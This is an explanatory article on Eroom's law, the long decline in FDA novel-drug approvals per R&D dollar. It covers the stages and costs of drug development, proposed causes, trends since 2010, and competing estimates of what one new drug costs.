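# Eroom's law and why high-throughput screening did not speed up drug development

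## How drugs are found, and what Eroom's law says

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research and development (R&D) spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Jack Scannell, then an analyst of drug-company shares, and three colleagues named it in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years. Approvals per dollar fell even though the laboratory tools for making and testing possible drugs improved greatly over the same sixty years, some of them as fast as computer chips or faster.

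### From a target to a medicine

Many drugs are small molecules, compounds of a few dozen atoms that a patient can often swallow as a tablet. Suppose a company wants one for a chronic inflammatory disease. Its biologists first choose a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. This might be an enzyme that is overactive in inflamed tissue. Nobody yet knows whether blocking the enzyme will make a patient better.

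The team then builds an assay, a laboratory test that gives each compound a score. A simple assay mixes the purified enzyme with a compound and measures how much the enzyme slows down. In high-throughput screening (HTS), robots run such an assay on a very large collection, often around a million compounds. The few that score well in both the first test and a repeat are called hits. A hit is rarely fit to be a drug. It may bind weakly, dissolve badly or stick to many other proteins.

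So chemists make variants of the best hits. They design a compound, make it, test it and use the result to design the next, repeating this design-make-test loop many times. A hit family that improves this way becomes a lead, and further work on it is called lead optimisation. Besides binding tightly, the compound has to get from the gut into the blood, last long enough before the liver breaks it down, reach the inflamed tissue and not harm the heart. A change that helps with one of these often hurts another.

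Researchers then test the remaining compounds in animals. They give each compound to animals with a condition resembling the human disease, to see whether it helps, and to healthy animals at high doses, to see what damage it does. If the results look good enough, the company asks the FDA for permission to begin trials in people.

Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, and typically involves 20 to 80 people, according to *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery*. Phase II, with 100 to 300 people, usually gives the first serious evidence on whether the drug works. Phase III compares it with existing treatment in a larger group. The company then sends its results to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the company may sell the drug. A compound approved for the first time counts as a novel drug, which is either a new molecular entity, as here,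 or a new biologic, such as an antibody.

### Time, money and odds at each stage

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage costs. They based their figures on clinical trial contracts that companies negotiated between 2000 and 2018, and took the odds of passing each stage from published studies. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a more recent set of odds, covering 2014 to 2023, from Citeline, a firm that tracks drug programmes. The table puts the two side by side.

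| Stage | Length (months) | People per trial | Cash cost per candidate (2018 $ million) | Share that advances (published studies) | Share that advances (Citeline, 2014–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31 | – | 11.8 | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 28 | 51 | 7.1 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 34 | 235 | 21.0 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 38 | 630 | 89.3 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 | – | 2.6 | 88% | 92% |

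Multiplying down each column from Phase I gives a compound about one chance in eight of approval on Sertkaya and colleagues' odds and one in fifteen (6.7%) on Citeline's. (Sertkaya and colleagues' headline figure, 8.5%, counts from the stage before human trials, so it is not directly comparable with Citeline's.) The 6.7% figure is based on 10,954 programmes, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, and the rate varies widely by disease: 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. The overall rate was higher in 2014, at 10.4%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*.

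Phase II is the hardest stage to pass on either set of odds because it is often the first real test of whether the drug's target was the right choice. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) pooled published data on why drugs fail in trials and attributed about 77% of failures to biology, mainly drugs that did too little or caused harm. The rest were commercial or strategic decisions, or cases where the company gave no clear reason.

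The same synthesis, which covers failure rates since 1963, reports that on average 89.7% of the drugs that entered Phase I in the 1960s never reached approval, compared with 79.5% in the 1980s and 90.8% in the 2010s. Several of its authors work for organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and the figures for the early decades come from surveys that often covered fewer than 100 drugs, so the lower rate in the 1980s may not mean much. Still, only a large error could hide a steady improvement.

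The stages of development overlap somewhat. Sertkaya and colleagues' intervals from the start of one stage to the start of the next add up to just under ten years, about seven of them from the start of Phase I. Recent programmes look slower. Clinical development alone took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an executive of IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. Much of this time is spent waiting. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months. Gaps between trials took up about 17 months of a typical programme in 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, and three months more in 2025, according to its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). None of these figures includes the years spent choosing a target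 and screening for hits.

### Why failures dominate the cost

Sertkaya and colleagues put the cash cost of a single successful drug at $172.7 million, including studies after launch. Companies also pay for the candidates that fail, so the spending per approval at each stage is the cost per candidate divided by the chance that a candidate entering that stage reaches the market. The work before human trials costs $11.8 million per candidate, and 8.5% of candidates at that stage eventually succeed, so a company pays for about twelve of them per approval, or $139 million. The same calculation gives about $57 million for Phase I, $101 million for Phase II and $154 million for Phase III. With everything included, the total is $515.8 million. Two-thirds of that is spent on compounds that never become drugs, though Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate nearer three-quarters.

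Delay adds further to the cost because investors could have earned a return on their money elsewhere. Sertkaya and colleagues set that return at 11% a year. At that rate, a dollar spent eight and a half years before approval, roughly the midpoint of the work before human trials, counts as about $2.50. Including this cost raises the total to $879.3 million.

On these figures, doubling the share of candidates that pass Phase II would save slightly more than making all the work before human trials free. If that work were free, the cost per approved drug (leaving out the charge for capital) would fall by $139 million, or 27%. If it cost what it does today but twice the share of candidates passed Phase II, with the later odds unchanged, each approval would need half as many candidates in the laboratory, in Phase I and in Phase II, which would save about $148 million. The comparison is rough, because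 Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on spending before human trials and estimated it using a ratio from an older study.

### The puzzle

Eroom's law summarizes this process as a ratio, the number of novel drugs approved by the FDA divided by the R&D spending of drug and biotechnology companies, including spending on failures. Halving every nine years for sixty years reduces the ratio by a factor of about 100. Scannell gives that round number in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, though the more usual figure is about 80. Approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while the spending per approval grew. Since then the ratio has been roughly flat. Despite its name, Eroom's law describes a trend and implies no mechanism.

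The tools for finding drugs, meanwhile, improved greatly. Combinatorial chemistry, which builds large families of compounds by joining chemical pieces in many combinations, let one chemist make about 800 times as many compounds. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. Scannell also lists X-ray crystallography, which shows the shape of a protein and so where a drug might fit, along with computer-aided drug design and HTS itself. The industry adopted these methods widely, and many became cheaper by orders of magnitude.

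Such gains might have made drugs cheaper to develop in two ways. They could reduce the cost of early work, though on the figures above that would save at most about a quarter of the total. They could also improve the candidates that enter trials, so that more of them pass. The potential savings are larger here, but pass rates show no sign of this improvement across the industry as a whole. If the new tools failed to help, that would explain why the cost of a drug did not fall, but it would not explain why the cost rose.

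### The proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes of Eroom's law in 2012. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that each new drug must beat a growing number of good older drugs, most of them now cheap, as if new pop songs had to be better than the Beatles' while the Beatles' records were free. The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators have demanded more evidence after each drug scandal and have seldom relaxed their demands later. This began with the 1962 American law that followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. The "throw money at it" tendency is the habit, formed when returns were high, of responding to difficulties by adding people and money. The "basic research–brute force" bias, or brute-force bias, is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a compound will prove safe and effective in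 people.

Scannell, who now runs a small biotechnology company, told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he still thinks the four causes are broadly correct for 1950 to 2010. He would rename the second because regulators' caution probably reflects what society expects of them. He would also describe the contents of the fourth differently, as his later work explains.

That work concerns decision tools, meaning anything a company uses to score candidates and decide which go forward, such as an assay, an animal model, a computer model or a committee. The predictive validity of such a tool is the correlation, across candidates, between its scores and the candidates' real usefulness in patients. A tool with high predictive validity would rank candidates in nearly the same order as testing them all in patients. Scannell argues that a modest difference in this correlation can matter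 more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many compounds. He also thinks that the stock of useful models has deteriorated because companies stop using models that have already led to good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, but once the resulting drugs became cheap generics, companies lost their commercial reason to keep using the models. The diseases that still offer a market, such as Alzheimer's disease and advanced solid cancers, tend to be those with poor models.

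This history bears on how fast a very capable AI could turn thought into physical results. Such a system would make designing molecules much cheaper, but design and early testing already became much cheaper, several times over, while trials in patients remained slow. Scannell told Lubroth that the wilder forecasts for AI in drug R&D are "just preposterous", since regulation, markets and working practices would all have to change along with the technology. He is more hopeful about firms that start with good human data and use AI to get more out of it. Used this way, AI might pick better candidates as well as more of them, which the earlier tools, taken together, do not seem to have done.

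## Counting approvals against spending, 1950 to 2026

Scannell and his colleagues built their 2012 curve by dividing approvals by spending for each year from 1950 to 2010. They counted every novel drug that the FDA approved, whoever had developed it. For spending, they took the R&D budgets that members of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main US trade association, reported in its annual survey, and adjusted them for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving covers the same vertical distance, the results fall in a nearly straight line.

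An 80-fold fall is about 6.3 halvings, since 2 to the power of 6.3 is roughly 80. Over sixty years, that is one halving every 9.5 years, or a decline of about 7% a year. Rounding this to "every nine years" gives 6.7 halvings, or about a 100-fold fall, but the difference is not important.

### Faults in the data, and checks on them

Many biotechnology firms do not belong to PhRMA, so the curve includes their drugs but omits their spending. Scannell and his colleagues noted that the whole industry had spent 30–40% more than PhRMA's members since 2004, so the ratio for those years is too high. If the members accounted for nearly all spending in 1950, correcting the later figures would increase the fall from 80-fold to about 104- to 112-fold. If the survey missed a similar share in 1950, the corrections would cancel out. Either way, the error is small compared with the trend, because a factor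 of 1.4 is only about half a halving.

Inflation is harder to correct for, because adjusting for general prices does not remove increases in scientists' pay beyond inflation. Real pay in rich countries rose considerably between 1950 and 2010. If it tripled and research costs rose in proportion, that alone would explain 1.6 of the 6.3 halvings, without any change in how much work a new drug takes. The remaining fall would be about 27-fold.

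The money that companies spend in a given year mostly pays for drugs that the FDA will approve much later. Scannell and his colleagues allowed for this delay by comparing approvals with spending five years earlier, and they found the same decline in approvals per dollar. Approvals changed little over the period, so spending must have grown by roughly 7–8% a year. At that steady rate, spending five years earlier is always about 30% lower, which raises every point on the curve by about 44% but leaves the rate of decline unchanged. A ten-year delay would roughly double every point, with the same rate of decline. The delay affects that rate only when the growth of spending changes, as it may have done around 2010.

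The rate of decline was also fairly similar across separate ten-year periods, so no single decade produced most of the fall.

The ratio of approvals to spending dips after the 1962 law and rises for a few years in the 1990s. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and clear a backlog. It approved more than 50 novel drugs in 1996, a record at the time. A small group of HIV drugs also arrived in those years. Companies had done most of the research for the backlogged drugs long before, so the rise reflects the speed of the FDA more than the productivity of laboratories. Once the backlog was gone, the ratio returned to its earlier path.

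Scannell and his colleagues expected the trend to break within five to seven years, partly because investors, who had tolerated growing research budgets while returns were high, were pressing companies to cut them. Such cuts quickly improve the ratio of approvals to spending, because spending falls at once while approvals keep arriving from research paid for years earlier. Some improvement was therefore likely even if nobody got better at finding drugs.

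### Approvals since 2010

The trend broke sooner than expected. Conde, Pande and Richardson (2020), in *Journal Club*, pointed out that it seems to have turned in 2010, the last year on the original curve. FDA approvals then rose to about twice their earlier level.

| Period | Novel drugs approved in each year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 24, 17, 21, 36, 20 | 23.6 |
| 2006–2010 | 22, 18, 24, 26, 21 | 22.2 |
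| 2011–2015 | 30, 39, 27, 41, 45 | 36.4 |
| 2016–2020 | 22, 46, 59, 48, 53 | 45.6 |
| 2021–2025 | 50, 37, 55, 50, 46 | 47.6 |

The 2025 total of 46 was lower than in the previous two years, though BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) calls it in line with recent years. The 2026 total is already higher, with at least 49 approvals by 24 November. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, and the agency approved at least three more drugs in November. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026), a page that software compiles from FDA records, lists asundexian, which helps prevent strokes. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026) lists two cancer drugs, giredestrant and bezuclastinib.

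Counts from different outlets often differ slightly because they include different products. The figures above cover only the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which handles most drugs and antibodies, and leave out the vaccines and gene therapies reviewed by another part of the agency. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts ten new biologics in 2025 in addition to the 46. BioSpace's *Cancer, rare disease dominate FDA approvals in H1 2026* (2026) gives 26 approvals for the first half of 2026, including a gene therapy for deafness, while the drug centre's list has 23. The choice hardly affects the long trend, but comparisons between years have to use the same definition.

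### Whether the law is broken

In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 follow-up, Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues reported that approvals per dollar had stopped falling around 2010 and had since risen somewhat. One explanation they discussed was better information about which targets matter in people, including evidence from human genetics. Three of the four worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises large drug companies and paid for the research. The explanation therefore warrants some caution, but the FDA's own counts clearly show the jump in approvals.

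The results in *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) are less encouraging. Efficiency had stabilised, but the study found no sustained recovery because too many drugs were still failing late in development. It combines the finances of the 200 largest drug companies with FDA approvals and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, and estimates spending at more than $3.5 billion per novel drug.

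Despite their contrasting titles, both accounts accept that the steep decline stopped. They differ mainly on whether a lasting rise has replaced it. The later study had several more years of data, and the fall in Citeline's pass rates since 2014 also supports its caution.

Scannell told Lubroth in 2026 that the ratio of approvals to spending has "bumped around flat" since 2010. If he is right, real spending must have roughly doubled since then, as approvals did.

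A flat ratio is still a large change from the old trend. If approvals per dollar had kept halving every 9.5 years, they would now be less than a third of their 2010 level. But a flat ratio also means the industry has recovered almost none of the earlier 80-fold loss.

The number of drugs in development grew faster than approvals did. Citeline counted 5,995 in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). At the start of 2026 it counted 22,940, down 3.9%, which was the first fall since the mid-1990s. Citeline thinks that a change in its data systems inflated the 2025 figure and that the true number has probably been fairly flat for a few years.

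Comparing these counts with approvals gives a rough measure of yield. The FDA approved about four novel drugs a year for every thousand in development in the early 2000s, and about two in the early 2020s. The comparison is imprecise because Citeline counts projects worldwide, including those meant for other markets, as well as approved drugs that companies are testing for new uses. A fast-growing pipeline also contains many young projects that have not had time to succeed. Still, there is no sign in these figures that companies got better at choosing candidates as they took on more.

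### Returns on the money

Investors care about income as well as approvals, and the two can move in opposite directions. Scannell told Lubroth that the industry earned stable and unusually high returns on R&D from at least the 1960s until about 2000. On the Eroom trend, approvals per dollar fell about 18-fold over those forty years, but each successful drug brought in much more money. While that lasted, the decline gave companies little financial reason to change how they worked.

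Since 2010 the consultancy Deloitte has estimated the return that a group of large companies can expect on their drugs in late development. The group is now the 20 companies that spent the most on R&D in 2020. Deloitte's measure is the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which forecast income from the drugs would just repay the cost of developing them, including failures. The estimate fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. Over that period, costs per drug rose and forecasts of peak sales fell.

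Deloitte's calculated return jumped to 6.8% in 2021, when the pipelines contained valuable COVID-19 products, and dropped to 1.2% in 2022, the lowest figure in the series. The drop came partly because regulators had approved those products. The calculation covers only the late-stage pipeline, which a drug leaves once it is on sale, so an approval can lower the return. The 2022 drop is therefore poor evidence that research had got worse, and the later recovery should be treated with the same caution as evidence that it had improved.

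By 2025 the return was back at 7.0%, its third rise in a row. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* attributes much of this to GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. They account for an estimated 38% of the income Deloitte expects from the late-stage pipeline. Excluding them, the return fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.9%. The median company expects a return of 4.0%, and three-quarters of the companies are below the average.

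The 2.9% return is too harsh a measure of the whole industry because it leaves out the period's biggest success, and drug companies have always depended on a few very profitable products. It is more useful for testing whether the improvement is general, which it seems not to be, because the return on everything else fell. Even the full 7.0% is below the 11% that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed investors could earn elsewhere. Scannell also thinks recent returns were probably below the cost of capital, with perhaps a small rise lately that he attributes mainly to GLP-1 drugs.

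### What one approval is worth

Eroom's law gives every novel drug the same weight. The 2026 list contains daraxonrasib, for metastatic pancreatic cancer, and orforglipron, an obesity pill that very large numbers of people could take. It also contains two new insulins for type 2 diabetes, which doctors could already treat with many insulins, and three agents that only help doctors read scans.

The FDA warns that it classes some drugs as new molecular entities for administrative purposes, even though their active ingredients are closely related to ones it has already approved. The 2026 list includes a version of bevacizumab for an eye disease, although the agency first approved bevacizumab as a cancer drug in 2004.

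Better drugs are unlikely to explain all of the fall in the ratio. To cancel an 80-fold fall, the average novel drug of 2010 would have to be worth about 80 times as much as the average one of 1950. That is hard to believe, because the 1950s brought the first antipsychotics and the thiazide diuretics, which doctors still prescribe for high blood pressure. However, companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until the 1962 law, so the early totals probably include some drugs that did very little. A count weighted by benefit to patients might well decline less steeply than the raw count, but it is difficult to think of a plausible weighting that would remove the decline.

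Changes in the mix of drugs matter more over the shorter period since 2010, because the movement to explain is much smaller. Half of the 46 novel drugs of 2025 had orphan designation, a status for drugs against rare diseases, generally those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. Trials for such diseases are often small, since there are few patients to enrol. If an orphan drug cost half as much to develop as any other, and the orphan share of approvals rose from a quarter to a half, approvals per dollar would rise by about 17% even if companies were no better at developing either kind. Fewer patients would benefit, too. In Deloitte's figures, rare-disease drugs make up 36% of the late-stage pipeline and 18% of its expected value.

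The amount of evidence behind an approval also varies a great deal. The main trial of asundexian enrolled 12,327 people, because strokes are uncommon enough in any one year that a smaller trial could easily have missed the benefit. It found 26% fewer ischaemic strokes than with placebo. Cancer trials can often measure how long patients go before their disease worsens or they die, which gives a result sooner than waiting to show that patients live longer. Bezuclastinib, for a tumour of the digestive tract, won approval after a trial in which this time was typically 16.5 months when it was taken with an older drug, against 9.2 months on the older drug alone.

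At least ten of the first 46 drugs of 2026 treat cancers, and cancer accounted for 38.6% of the programmes that joined Citeline's pipeline in 2025. Only 4.7% of cancer drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, so companies have to pay for many failures. It is unclear from these numbers whether the move towards cancer raised or lowered approvals per dollar overall.

### What the totals can show about causes

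It helps to split the ratio into two parts:

approvals ÷ spending = (approvals ÷ candidates entering trials) × (candidates entering trials ÷ spending)

In the synthesis by Filipova and colleagues, about 10.3% of the drugs that entered Phase I in the 1960s reached approval, compared with about 9.2% in the 2010s, a fall of roughly a tenth. The Eroom trend implies that approvals per dollar fell about 27-fold from 1965 to 2010. So if the early approval rates are even approximately right, nearly all of the decline came from companies spending far more for each candidate they brought into trials, counting both the laboratory work and the trials themselves.

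This narrows the question but does not settle it. Trials may have grown because regulators demanded more evidence, or because a new drug had to show a small advantage over a good old one. Companies may also have hired more people than they needed. A steady pass rate does not mean that the tools for choosing candidates stayed equally good, because better tools could have offset a move to harder diseases, or worse tools could have offset better knowledge of safety.

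Approval and spending figures cannot show why spending rose. Drugs may have become harder to find, so that companies had to spend more to keep approvals at 20 to 30 a year, or companies may have spent more because they could afford to, with little effect on approvals. In both cases, doubling spending while approvals stay constant halves the number of approvals per dollar. A company could safely cut its budget only if the second explanation were true.

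Dates provide somewhat firmer evidence. Companies adopted HTS widely in the 1990s, when approvals per dollar had already been falling for about forty years, so HTS cannot have started the decline. The trend shows no obvious break after HTS was adopted, but a moderate benefit would be easy to miss. At a decline of 7% a year, a technology that made the whole process 25% more productive would offset only about three years of the trend, and the bump from the FDA's backlog in the same decade would make that harder to see. The curve does make a tenfold gain unlikely, unless something else became about ten times worse at nearly the same time.

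## Estimates of what one new drug costs

Dividing the industry's spending by its approvals gives an average cost per approval, but the spending includes money for improving old drugs. Economists have therefore also tried to estimate the cost of individual new drugs. Sertkaya and colleagues found earlier estimates ranging from $314 million to $4.46 billion. Some of this variation reflects real differences between drugs. Sertkaya's team calculated that, including failures and the cost of capital, an average drug against infections costs $379 million and an average cancer drug $1.2 billion. Much of the remaining variation comes from choices about what to count.

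### How the calculation works

Most estimates charge each approved drug for the failures and for the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, known as the cost of capital. The total is the capitalised cost:

capitalised cost = sum over stages of (c ÷ p) × (1 + r)^t

Here c is the cost per candidate in a stage, p is the chance of approval for a candidate entering it, r is the yearly cost of capital above inflation, and t is the number of years from the middle of the stage to approval.

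In a hypothetical company, half of the laboratory candidates enter Phase I, half of those pass Phase I, and 60% of the drugs in Phase III reach the market. In the optimistic scenario, half of the candidates pass Phase II and the cost of capital is 6% a year. In the pessimistic scenario, only a quarter pass Phase II and the cost of capital is 11%. Everything else is the same.

| Stage | Cost per candidate ($ million) | Years to approval | Chance of approval, optimistic | Cost per approval, optimistic ($ million) | Chance of approval, pessimistic | Cost per approval, pessimistic ($ million) |
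|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 6 | 10 | 7.5% | 143 | 3.75% | 454 |
| Phase I | 12 | 8 | 15% | 128 | 7.5% | 369 |
| Phase II | 30 | 6 | 30% | 142 | 15% | 374 |
| Phase III and review | 120 | 3 | 60% | 238 | 60% | 274 |
| Total | 168 | | | 651 | | 1,471 |

The estimated cost of the same laboratory work and trials can therefore be either $651 million or $1.47 billion, depending on the assumed pass rate and cost of capital. The lower pass rate alone would raise the lower estimate to $1.06 billion, and the higher cost of capital alone would raise it to $872 million. Leaving out both failures and the cost of capital would give $168 million. All of these figures are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things.

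Delays add the most to a drug's cost at the end of the process, because they postpone the return on all the earlier spending. DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues calculated in *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (1991) that cutting a year from the FDA's review would save $19 million of a total of $231 million, compared with $8 million for cutting a year from the laboratory stage.

### Surveys of drug companies

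Joseph DiMasi, an economist at Tufts University, has led the best-known series of estimates. He and his colleagues asked companies for their yearly spending on a random sample of compounds the companies had discovered themselves, including compounds they later dropped. They took the success rate from a larger database. Companies could not assign most laboratory spending to particular compounds, so the economists estimated it from the share of each company's total budget spent on work before human trials.

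The 1991 study used a 23% success rate from the start of human trials and a 9% cost of capital. Its estimate ranged from $197 million to $287 million when the success rate was varied from 20% to 25% and the cost of capital from 8% to 10%. *The price of innovation* (DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski, 2003) repeated the analysis for later drugs and estimated $802 million, about half of it cost of capital.

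The third study is the source of the "$2.6 billion pill" often cited in arguments about drug prices. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated that each approved drug costs $1.4 billion in cash, or $2.56 billion including the cost of capital. Laboratory work made up $430 million of the cash, but the cost of capital over the long wait for approval raised that part to $1.1 billion. Studies after approval would bring the total to $2.87 billion.

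### Estimates from public records

Other researchers wanted figures that outsiders could check. Prasad and Mailankody (2017), in *Research and Development Spending to Bring a Single Cancer Drug to Market*, added up the R&D spending in the public accounts of ten companies that had each won approval for one cancer drug. The total includes those companies' own failed drugs but leaves out companies that never got a drug approved. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* (2025) divides the money that start-ups raised by the number of drugs they got approved. It has the same weakness, because it covers only start-ups with at least one approval. If five start-ups each spend $300 million and only one gets a drug approved, that company's accounts show a cost of $300 million, but investors paid $1.5 billion across all five.

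*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) avoided this problem by adding an allowance for failures based on published success rates. But companies had disclosed usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, according to *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2022), which reused the data. Small companies with few products are the most likely to reveal what a single drug cost, so the sample may not represent large companies.

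Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, found a way to include large companies. The researchers, most of them at the RAND Corporation, compared the R&D spending of 268 companies with the number of patient-months in their trials. A patient-month is one patient enrolled for one month. Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,500 more in total R&D spending. The researchers then multiplied this amount by the number of patient-months behind each of 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019, and adjusted the results for the cost of capital and for failed drugs.

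The mean cost per drug was $1.31 billion and the median was $708 million. A few very expensive drugs caused much of the difference. Removing two of them reduced the mean to $950 million but reduced the median by less than 10%. One was a cancer drug tested for many uses at once, and the other was an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials.

| Study | Drugs covered | Source of costs | Cost of capital | Capitalised cost per approval |
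|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues (1991) | 93 first tested in people 1970–1982 | 12 companies, confidential | 9% | $231 million (1987 dollars) |
| DiMasi and colleagues (2003) | 68 first tested 1983–1994 | 10 companies, confidential | 11% | $802 million (2000 dollars) |
| DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | 106 first tested 1995–2007 | 10 companies, confidential | 10.5% | $2,558 million (2013 dollars) |
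| Prasad and Mailankody (2017) | 10 cancer drugs | Public accounts | 7% | Median $757 million (2017 dollars) |
| Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), as first published | 63 approved 2009–2018 | Public accounts | 10.5% | Median $985 million, mean $1.3 billion (2018 dollars) |
| Sertkaya and colleagues (2024) | Average across 13 disease areas | Trial contracts, 2000–2018 | 11% | $879 million (2018 dollars) |
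| Mulcahy and colleagues (2025) | 38 approved in 2019 | Public accounts and trial records | 8.1% | Median $708 million, mean $1.31 billion (2019 dollars) |

Mulcahy and colleagues recommend the median for describing a typical drug. The mean is the right figure for measuring an industry's productivity, because companies also have to pay for the drugs that are expensive to develop. If each of the 38 drugs had cost the median amount, the total would have been $27 billion. The estimated total was about $50 billion, which is the mean multiplied by 38.

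DiMasi's 2016 figure is roughly three times Sertkaya's after inflation. Sertkaya and colleagues suggest that different success rates and durations may account for their lower cash costs, but the success rates from Phase I are almost the same, at 12.5% and 11.8%, and the costs of capital are also close. Nearly all of the gap comes from the cost of the trials. Taking one candidate through all three phases costs $117 million on Sertkaya's figures and $339 million on DiMasi's. Missing data may explain some of this difference, since Sertkaya and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their records of early and foreign trials.

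Orphan drugs show how strongly the success rate can affect the estimated cost of a new drug. Jayasundara, Hollis and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs*, put the clinical cost per candidate entering trials at $96 million for orphan drugs and $43 million for others. Yet the cost per approval was lower for orphan drugs, at $291 million against $412 million. Dividing the cost per candidate by the cost per approval gives success rates of about 33% for orphan drugs and 10% for others. All these costs leave out the laboratory stage, which is one reason they look so low.

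### Why whole-company figures are higher

Deloitte estimates that its group of 20 large companies spent an average of $2.67 billion in 2025 to bring a drug from discovery to launch. This is the newest estimate and about twice the mean that Mulcahy and colleagues found for 2019.

Dividing spending by approvals in Mulcahy and colleagues' own data gives a similar number. The companies they covered spent roughly $130 billion on R&D in 2019, and the FDA approved 48 novel drugs that year, or $2.7 billion per drug before the cost of capital. One likely reason this figure is higher than their estimate is that companies keep testing drugs after the first approval, to win new uses or to meet regulators' demands. Company R&D budgets include those trials, but Mulcahy and colleagues stopped counting at the first approval. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* also uses company-wide finances, so its estimate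 of more than $3.5 billion is probably high for the same reason.

### The dispute over industry estimates

Drug companies use high cost estimates to defend high prices, so critics have looked closely at where the estimates come from. Tufts' research centre receives unrestricted grants from drug and biotechnology companies, though DiMasi and colleagues received no outside money for the 2016 study. Love (2016) calls them "three industry consultants" in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*.

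A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the data. The companies knew what the survey was for, and they decided which spending to report as R&D. Participation was also voluntary. For the 2003 study, DiMasi and colleagues approached 24 companies and got usable data from ten. The researchers chose compounds at random within those ten, but this cannot correct for differences between them and the other fourteen companies.

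DiMasi and colleagues have replied with outside checks. In 1991 they made a separate estimate from published industry totals and got $250–270 million, slightly more than the $231 million from their survey. They note in *The price of innovation* that the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress, reviewed the 1991 study in 1993 and found its cash costs reasonably accurate. These checks support the oldest estimate much better than the newest. The later studies based on public records mostly gave lower estimates. Even with an 11% cost of capital, Mulcahy and colleagues got a mean of only $1.51 billion, against about $2.8 billion for DiMasi's 2016 estimate in similar dollars.

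*Demythologizing the High Costs of Pharmaceutical Research* (Light and Warburton, 2011) is the best-known attack on the $802 million figure. Light and Warburton objected to the secrecy of the data, to the focus on compounds that companies had discovered themselves, and to counting pre-tax costs and forgone profits. They estimated a median of $43 million for the company's share of development, excluding the cost of discovery. Most of the gap comes from what the lower estimate leaves out.

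Whether to use pre-tax or after-tax costs depends largely on whose cost is being measured. When the main US corporate tax rate was 35%, a dollar of deductible research cost a profitable company about 65 cents after tax. DiMasi and colleagues used pre-tax figures because they wanted to measure the resources that a new drug uses, and a tax deduction does not reduce the number of chemists or patients the drug needs. After-tax costs are more useful for estimating how much shareholders risked.

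Company figures leave out the cost of public research. The US National Institutes of Health spent nearly $30 billion in 2013, when the FDA approved 27 novel drugs. Dividing all of that spending among those drugs would add $1.1 billion to each, which is far too much because the institutes also fund a great deal besides drug research. The share to include depends on what counts as a public contribution. DiMasi and colleagues traced under 7% of the drugs approved in the 1990s to government, universities and other non-profit bodies. Nayak, Avorn and Kesselheim also counted late-stage research contributions recorded in patents and drug histories. They found public support behind 19% of drugs approved from 2008 to 2017, and another 6% came from companies spun out of publicly supported research.

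The cost of capital is harder to dismiss than Light and Warburton suggest. Investors who wait ten years for a return give up what they could have earned elsewhere, and a company that ignored this would choose bad projects. But the right rate is uncertain, and not all reviewers have argued for a lower one. The Office of Technology Assessment thought riskier early research should carry a higher rate, up to 14%, which would have added about $100 million to the 1991 estimate.

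### Which disputes could change the trend

Several of these arguments don't apply to Eroom's law, because it is based on actual spending divided by the number of approvals. This calculation doesn't include a cost of capital or an estimated success rate, and it doesn't require choosing between a mean and a median. But it uses spending figures that companies report themselves, so the concern about industry data still applies.

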